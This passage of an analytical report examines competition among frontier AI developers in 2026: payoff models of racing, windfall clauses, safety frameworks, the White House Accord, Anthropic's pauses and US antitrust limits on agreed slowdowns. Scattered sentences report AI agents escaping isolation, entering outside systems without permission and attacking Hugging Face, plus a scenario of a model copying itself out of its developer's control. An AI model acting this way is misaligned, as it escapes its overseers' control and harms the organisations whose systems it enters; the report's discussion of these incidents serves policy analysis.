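If the teams value the donation half as much as winning the money, each team's expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.31, even though the winner gives away half the prize. Bova and colleagues suggest making the clause a promise that takes effect only if every competitor signs.

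The clause does nothing if developers don't care about the causes that receive the money. It can also fail if only the winner cares. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit the winning company's managers, who would gain wealth and power at the expense of its shareholders. A chief executive who expects to direct the donations would have as much reason to win as before, and so would a rival who dislikes how that executive would spend the money. A company with transformative AI might also be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

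Little seems to have come of the idea. Valenti, in *The Intelligence Dividend*, a 2026 proposal by a self-described non-economist, writes that the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf since". OpenAI once had a similar measure, a limit on investors' returns, but dropped it when it restructured in October 2025. Nolan (2025) reports that OpenAI's non-profit foundation promised $25 billion for health and for helping society withstand disruption from AI. Unlike a windfall payment, this fixed sum does not grow with OpenAI's profits.

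Cross-shareholdings could also reduce what a company loses by falling behind. Suppose A and B each own a share s of the other, and each gives its own result a weight of 1 − s and the other's a weight of s. At h = 1, if B paces, A gets 7 by pacing and 9(1 − s) + 2s by racing. Mutual pacing becomes an equilibrium once s reaches 2/7, or about 29%. Above 3/7, or about 43%, pacing is better for A even if B races. But the owners would still ignore the public's loss, and would race together if that paid them more. Stakes can also be one-sided. Microsoft's large holding in OpenAI gives Microsoft a reason to want OpenAI to do well, but gives OpenAI no matching interest in Microsoft.

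OpenAI's 2018 charter went further by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if the leader is 0.2 ahead of OpenAI and 0.6 ahead of the next team, and e = 1, OpenAI's withdrawal would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 40%. But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival qualified, when it had the most to lose by stepping aside.

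According to Euronews (2026), the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. In the same month, a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft that tied Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached AGI came to an end. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

### The race to the top

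Amodei thinks markets already reward safety to some extent, without a tax or a permit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November 2026 essay, restates his "Race to the Top" argument. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits join because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

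Suppose this kind of approval is worth r to a developer that paces. At h = 1, mutual pacing becomes an equilibrium when r reaches 2, and when r exceeds 3, pacing is better whatever the rival does. A strong enough reputation could therefore have the same effect as a tax, though Amodei does not claim that it is that strong. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field. His evidence about recruits is his own recollection, and he has an interest in the conclusion.

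Events in late 2026 offer some support. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations. Anthropic also copied OpenAI. After Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, Kaplan published Anthropic's "in kind". Soon after Amodei's September essay, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

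None of this proves that recruits or customers were responsible. OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face attack, and the White House had urged the industry to take steps like Anthropic's. Kaplan presents his disclosure as a contribution to shared measures for pacing, not a response to the market.

Other commitments have weakened under competition. OpenAI's principles no longer include its promise to assist a rival, and the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it became a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). Anthropic qualified its safety policy in February 2026 "in race against rivals", according to a Bloomberg headline in a newsletter by the law firm Cravath (2026). By November, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly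 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026).

That finding came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also shows how rivalry limits openness. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Redacting it may have been safer, but it leaves outsiders less able to check the conclusions.

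Companies copied practices that mostly required them to give up some privacy and staff time, but weakened promises that could have required them to stop work or let a rival win. These are too few cases to settle the matter, but they suggest that reputation encourages disclosure and testing more readily than it persuades a company to give up its lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared safety standards while defending competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power.

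### What customers will pay for

Customers have good reason to pay for some kinds of safety. A business does not want an AI agent that leaks its files or deletes its database, and it can switch suppliers if its agent does either. If preventing such failures is worth $30 a year to each of 100 million customers, a developer could spend up to $3 billion a year on prevention and recover the money through higher prices.

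Protecting everyone else is harder to sell. The $2 billion precaution in the tax example cuts expected harm by $50 billion, or $6.25 per person if the benefit is spread evenly over eight billion people. The developer's 100 million customers together gain $625 million, so they would not cover the cost even if each paid the full $6.25. Each customer would also be tempted to let the others pay.

Customers also cannot easily tell which developer is safer. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate for themselves. Even with expert help, customers could not have judged the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because it had not been released. Some safeguards make a product worse for the person paying. For example, a model that refuses dangerous questions about viruses will sometimes refuse a legitimate researcher.

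Some safety work protects both customers and the public. Training an agent to stay within its instructions protects the customer's database and may also make the agent less likely to attack a stranger. A developer that sells reliability therefore gives the public some protection, but it has no commercial reason to go beyond what its customers want. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's call for regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. Without such rules, safeguards against misuse might cost a company more than they earn it.

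Recruits may be a better source of pressure than customers, because many recruits care about harm to strangers and the best ones are hard to replace. But they can reward only what they can see before they join, and their influence may shrink as AI does more of the research.

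## What the leading developers have agreed and done

Developers have also made promises to governments and the public. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. Each company chose its own level, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

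Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and must strengthen security and safeguards if the model has it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published up to 2025. In them, the developers firmly promised to withhold a model that lacked the required safeguards, and named the people who would decide.

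California's frontier AI law gives the frameworks some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But a developer can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore legally withdraw a promise it finds too burdensome.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival does not match them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows this when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. According to Mengesha, Anthropic has also said that it can lower required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

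The reasoning is the same as in the payoff table for developers A and B when B is already racing. B has created the danger, so if A holds back, it loses business and protects hardly anyone. This reasoning holds only if a second unsafe model adds little to the risk. Under these clauses, the developer that wants to relax its safeguards also estimates how much danger doing so would add, and it has a commercial reason to choose a low figure.

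Such a clause can deter a rival, much as a grim trigger does. If B knows that A will respond by dropping its safeguards, B gains less by dropping its own first. With more developers, however, the clause can spread carelessness. If C ignores a threshold, B may relax its safeguards in response, and A may then do the same in response to B. All three could end up only as careful as the least careful company, as in Polborn's model.

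Mengesha likes that these clauses are public and conditional, but objects that they only weaken commitments. A clause could also strengthen a commitment, with a developer promising to adopt stricter safeguards as soon as its rivals do.

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*), and it needed no outside body's approval to do so.

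A company has some reason to drop a promise it does not expect to keep. In both versions of the payoff table, a developer that paces while its rival races gets the worst result, so a promise to stop alone is hard to believe. But at h = 4, each developer needs to be 75% sure that the other will pace, and a public promise by one of the leaders could have helped its rivals reach that confidence.

### Plans for when prevention fails

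The frameworks also contain little guidance on what companies should do together after an accident. In a March 2026 paper, Mengesha calls this the coordination gap. Developers have no shared vocabulary for failures that spread from one field to another and no agreed way to escalate a warning. They also don't know how their rivals would act once an internal alarm went off. In one of the paper's examples, a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

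The gap exists partly because preparation is a public good. A company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because publishing the conditions that would make them act would limit their options later.

Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Independent experts would write a set of accident scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and test them in regular exercises. Organisations might also post a bond, which they would lose if a trigger was met and they failed to act.

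After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, for example, it took several days to find out whose agents were responsible. An agreed procedure for asking every developer to check its own systems might have shortened the search, but it would not have prevented the attack. Mengesha accepts that companies might file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out. The registry could start with only willing participants, but someone would need the power to collect the bonds.

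### The staff letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced its link to the attack, employees of the leading companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the employees were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, but it committed neither company to anything.

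John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. This matters in an assurance game, where each developer needs to know that its rivals would prefer to pace development, and that they know it would too. He wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

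Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. The attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, had since changed his mind about slowing down. He said recursive self-improvement had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer. He now believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research.

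His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer lets them check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of antitrust law.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's.

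Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes its work easier to check but does not slow it down. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He has since estimated that American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he thinks democracies should not slow down by more than their lead. By his figures, the first two steps could therefore safely gain a year at most, the low end of what he hopes for.

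### Endorsements and a challenge

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour after it appeared, Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

None of these posts set a limit on capabilities or a date for slowing down. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI, too, would admit evaluators. He also said the company had too much safety work to go public that year.

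Public agreement can build the trust that cooperation in an assurance game requires. But the posts took almost no effort to write, so they are weak evidence that the companies are in an assurance game.

That night David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was either an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to obtain rules that favoured them. Sacks himself did not favour a slowdown, and said repeatedly that day that it could let China catch up.

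A refusal would not have proved Sacks right. Even a sincere developer may be unwilling to slow down alone, since doing so could lose it business to rivals and leave most of the danger in place. But that reason does not apply to safety measures that require little sacrifice, and ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

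Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A rule holding every developer to the same rate of progress would tend to keep the leader in front. That is a reason for someone other than the leader to write the rule, though the rule could still make the public safer.

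### The White House Accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord has no Chinese signatory.

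The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

| Layer | Its task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
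| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three and receive their reports |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no legal force, but it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord specifies no penalty for a company that ignores it, though doing so might anger an administration that had already held back models in June.

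None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which is useful but does not ensure that the controls are strict enough. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) also reports that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. Those practices had not always worked. OpenAI's agents had escaped their isolation in July, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission.

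Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems, and that executives had dismissed the warnings (Basu, 2026). If that report is right, OpenAI already had people doing some of the work of the accord's second layer, but its executives did not act on their warnings. A board committee that receives such warnings directly could help if it is willing to overrule the executives.

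### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic has made more specific promises than its rivals in recent months and has also attracted the most organised criticism. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its commitments to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

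Amodei sets out Anthropic's position in his second essay, of 30 November, and defends its strategy with the "Race to the Top" argument. He admits that the company has made mistakes, but says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

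That last promise is much weaker than the one Anthropic dropped in February. The old policy tied a pause to the company's failure to meet stated safety requirements, while the new promise depends on whether its leaders change their minds about AI as a whole. The company also now has public shareholders, who may resist a long pause.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic makes the world safer overall, because nobody can observe how fast its rivals would have moved without it or how much safety work they would have done. The critics are right that the company is helping to drive the race it warns about, but that does not show that its rivals would slow down if it left.

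Critics also say that Anthropic once lobbied to limit the government's power to intervene in AI. A spokesperson replied that the company's position on regulating before harm occurs has changed in recent years, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

### Anthropic's voluntary steps

Amodei's second essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. By full recursive self-improvement he means a process in which each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. Anthropic announced some first steps of its own at the same time:

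| Proposal for every frontier developer | What Anthropic is doing |
|---|---|
| A new frontier model may not help to improve its successors for 60–90 days | A 14-day wait, as an experiment |
| Regulators can block training or deployment if safeguards lag behind capabilities | A delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, from November to January |
| Independent evaluators have employee-like access | Work with embedded evaluators has begun |

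These steps bind only Anthropic, which can change them when it likes. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that it will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a different measure, a pause in general releases. A company can delay training a new model while still selling finished ones.

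*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident prompted the decision to pause. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to alignment, security and monitoring. Smaller-scale research continues and should recover some of the lost progress.

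The 14-day wait has drawn more criticism. It is meant to slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and an extreme level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

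Even that could be too high, because researchers keep working during the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is small because developers continue with their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The figures depend on an uncertain forecast of how AI will speed up research, but this explanation is plausible. The 60-day wait would still gain only about a third of a year, while Amodei hopes that pacing will gain a year or two.

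Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even two years would be too few. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about how hard it will be to align superintelligent AI. A domestic slowdown might succeed if one more year of work is enough, but if alignment takes ten, no plan limited by the American lead can provide the time.

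OpenAI's counterpart to these steps is Pachocki's proposal for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan explains it, a developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. This proposal is closer than a waiting period to the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because progress would depend on safety rather than elapsed time. But it remains a proposal, and someone would have to decide when a developer had reached each milestone.

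### Has anyone slowed down?

New models continued to appear after Amodei of Anthropic and Altman of OpenAI called for a slower pace in September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. On 17 November the independent tester Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, ranked Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

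Releases are a poor measure of pace, however. A model that comes out in November depends on training decisions from months earlier, so a developer that slowed down in September could still have several models to release. Another developer could stop releasing models but keep racing internally.

METR measures capabilities more directly through a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On 20 November, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

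This is good evidence that public models were still improving very quickly up to November. It is much weaker evidence about whether any developer had begun to slow down in the previous two months, because a trend needs many months of data and the newest models were probably in development before September. The estimate also tracks the best models available, so it would hardly change if one developer slowed down while a rival kept going.

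A small slowdown would be hard to detect even later. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length grows by about 30% in six weeks. If Anthropic's delay held its models back by the full six weeks, they would manage tasks of about 21 hours instead of 27. Differences between models and test sets could easily hide a gap of that size. A 14-day setback would reduce the 27 hours to about 25.

The trend also cannot show how fast developers would have gone without their promises. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so progress might have accelerated further without them, and a steady doubling time could reflect some restraint. Pacing is meant to let safety work keep up, and a steady doubling time would not show that it had.

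The best evidence about a single company comes from METR, which found that in October, the month after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Most of the increase came from Anthropic using its own AI in research, according to 凤凰网, so the waiting period at least targets the main cause. Anthropic's pretraining delay began in November, too late to affect METR's finding, and outsiders cannot yet tell how much it will slow progress.

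No comparable evidence exists for the other developers. Altman has said that OpenAI would slow down, but admitting outside evaluators and publishing its pretraining loss record do not by themselves slow development. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea of pacing, and xAI and Google signed the accord, but neither the endorsements nor the accord required any delay. By early December, only Anthropic had announced a delay of known length to a particular training run, and there was no sign that the frontier as a whole had slowed.

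### A secret worth keeping

Anthropic and OpenAI have cooperated more successfully on a narrower problem. On 5 December they published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

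Developers have a much stronger incentive to cooperate in withholding an attack on common cryptography than in slowing a race. In the payoff table, a developer that breaks away from mutual pacing gains 3 before counting its expected loss from disaster, h, so it holds back only if h is above 3. Publishing the attack would bring some prestige but few customers. If the prestige were worth 0.1, a developer would withhold the attack whenever its own expected loss from publication was above 0.1. That loss could be considerable, because AI companies rely on cryptography to protect their models and their customers' data.

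A developer that withholds its method also loses little if its rival publishes, whereas one that slows down alone may lose its place in the market. Everyone would see a published attack at once, while a secret training run can go unnoticed for months. The need for secrecy should fade as the world moves to the new standards. A slowdown in AI development has no such natural end, and the companies would have to keep trusting one another for as long as it lasted.

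Both companies can keep their methods secret while still improving the models that found the weaknesses. Their restraint cannot prevent someone else from making the same discovery. Two developers have already made it independently, and if American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, a third could do so before most of the internet has switched.

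## Whether antitrust law lets rivals agree to slow down

Anthropic could delay its own training run without asking anyone, but if it agreed with OpenAI that both would wait, the two companies might break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

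The ban covers only agreements, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not break it, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that competitors do not violate section 1 merely by watching one another and acting alike. The pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which each firm responds to its rival's visible progress, would therefore probably be lawful.

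AI developers cannot see most of one another's progress, so they would need promises and inspections to slow down together. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

### Illegal in itself or judged by its effects

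Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the companies cannot defend it by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as better or cheaper products.

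A joint promise to stop training or releasing models resembles a limit on output. A promise to improve models more slowly is also suspect because customers would get a worse product than competition would have given them. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled. Delaying that equipment would have harmed the public, whereas AI developers would say they were slowing down to protect it.

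Courts have good reason to be wary when rivals defend an agreement to slow down on safety grounds, because the agreement can be profitable even if the safety argument is false. Suppose AI posed no danger, so that h = 0 in the payoff table for developers A and B. They would still get 7 each by pacing together and only 6 each by racing, because racing costs them money.

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court rejected a similar defence from dentists who had jointly refused to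 send X-rays to insurers. The dentists had argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might deny patients the care they needed.

*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is a little more encouraging for developers. It concerned a limit on televised college football games. Such a limit would normally be illegal per se, but the Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams cannot compete without some common rules. It still struck the limit down. Developers could argue that advanced AI also needs common rules, though a court might reply that they already sell it without any.

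Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the market. But courts applying the rule of reason look mainly at competition, so they give little weight to that kind of harm. US regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At that value, if a slowdown made a year's AI subscription worth $12 less, reducing each subscriber's risk of death by little more than one in a million would make up for the loss, even before counting anyone else's safety. Under *Professional Engineers*, a court would probably refuse to make that comparison.

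### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

Felstead's 2025 paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, and his later articles suggest roughly this order:

| Cooperation | Legal risk | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | Low | Reports that reveal prices, customers or release dates |
| Joint testing | Low for released models, less certain for unreleased ones | Access that shows a rival's commercial plans |
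| Common safety standards | Usually low | Rules that keep out newcomers, or a promise not to exceed the standard |
| Delaying releases | High | A long delay with no specific danger behind it |
| Limiting the rate of progress | High | A limit with no end date, covering all future models |

Felstead expects courts to uphold most cooperation of the first three kinds, but fear of a lawsuit can deter companies even from lawful cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on those already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that worry about regulators may explain this limit. The International Center for Law & Economics raised the same concern with the government. If they are right, antitrust law may be discouraging developers from testing each other's unreleased models, the kind that attacked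 Hugging Face.

Companies are cautious even about sharing information. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. He said members had taken a conservative approach even to discussing how to detect distillation, in which one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model, and had not discussed how to counter it. An article in ProMarket argued that a coalition for defensive security work risked violating section 1. Anthropic had given companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft early access to its Mythos model for that work, a project that CEI, a free-market think tank, identifies as Project Glasswing.

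Joint delays are harder to defend. Suppose three American developers have similar models and want to release them first to trusted partners, so that Chinese companies cannot immediately distil them. Each developer gains little by holding back unless the other two do the same, but an agreement to wait would keep products from paying customers and could be illegal per se.

The legal risk of a pause also depends on its design. A direct contract between developers to stop work is the riskiest. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend because an independent body applies objective tests, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. A pause that each developer chooses independently carries little risk. Felstead applies the same distinction between independent and agreed action to OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start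 assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's agreement.

### Routes to permission

A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the plaintiffs' loss. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $12 each, the damages would be $360 million, on top of years of legal fees.

Even a small legal risk can make cooperation much harder. Suppose pacing by agreement gives each developer an expected legal cost of t. At h = 4, pacing is the better choice for developer A only if A thinks the probability that B will pace is above 3/(4 − t). This threshold is 75% without legal costs and 86% at t = 0.5. Once t reaches 1, pacing is not the better choice even if A is certain that B will pace.

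Companies have several ways to reduce this risk:

| Route | Procedure | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter | Companies describe a plan, and the department says whether it expects to sue | Some comfort about the department's intentions, but no immunity |
| Law on joint research and standards | Companies or a standards body notify the government | Rule of reason, and no triple damages |
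| Government-supervised agreement | Officials approve an agreement needed for national defence | A defence for actions taken under the agreement |
| Proposed exemption by Congress | Companies notify the Justice Department before a joint delay | A defence if they prove that safety was their purpose |
| Mandatory limit by Congress | Companies obey the limit | No violation, because they have not made an agreement |

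When asked for a review letter, the Justice Department can say that it does not presently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to say. It may change its position later, and its answer does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. According to Just Security, these reviews often take months. Felstead wrote in 2025 that AI developers had not yet used the procedure, perhaps because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

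The government could also publish general guidelines. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In 2026 they asked for public comments on possible replacements. The Mercatus Center proposed a presumption that joint AI research ventures help competition if they keep to activities such as research and testing. New guidelines could reassure company lawyers but, like a review letter, would not stop customers from suing.

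The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages in private suits to the plaintiffs' actual loss. Standards bodies get similar protection, but participating companies do not. The act could help with joint testing and safety standards. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so Felstead doubts that it covers a pause. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, have time limits and are open to review.

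Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. During the coronavirus pandemic, the government used this procedure to let companies coordinate medical supplies. It may be the best existing route to a supervised slowdown, but the president would have to want one.

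Informal approval from officials does not exempt competitors from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and accepted their scheme to raise prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House Accord therefore does not protect its signatories if their regular meetings on standards turn into an agreement to hold back products.

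### The bill before Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would go furthest. It would let companies share information about six kinds of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that threatens such harm. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice. Nine members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), from both parties, sponsored a matching bill.

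If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. The attorney general could also seek a court order to stop a delay that was likely to increase overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

The Just Security article, written by people who advised the bill's sponsors, argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. But the companies would only have to notify the Justice Department, not get its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. It would also keep the notices secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn what the leading developers had agreed. Publishing at least the length of a delay and the reason for it would make abuse easier to detect.

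The bill follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The agencies had issued guidance on such sharing in April 2014, but some uncertainty remained, and Congress took another 20 months to pass the law. Even after an exemption passes, it can be hard to keep in force. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a long-term renewal of the 2015 law had stalled.

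### European law

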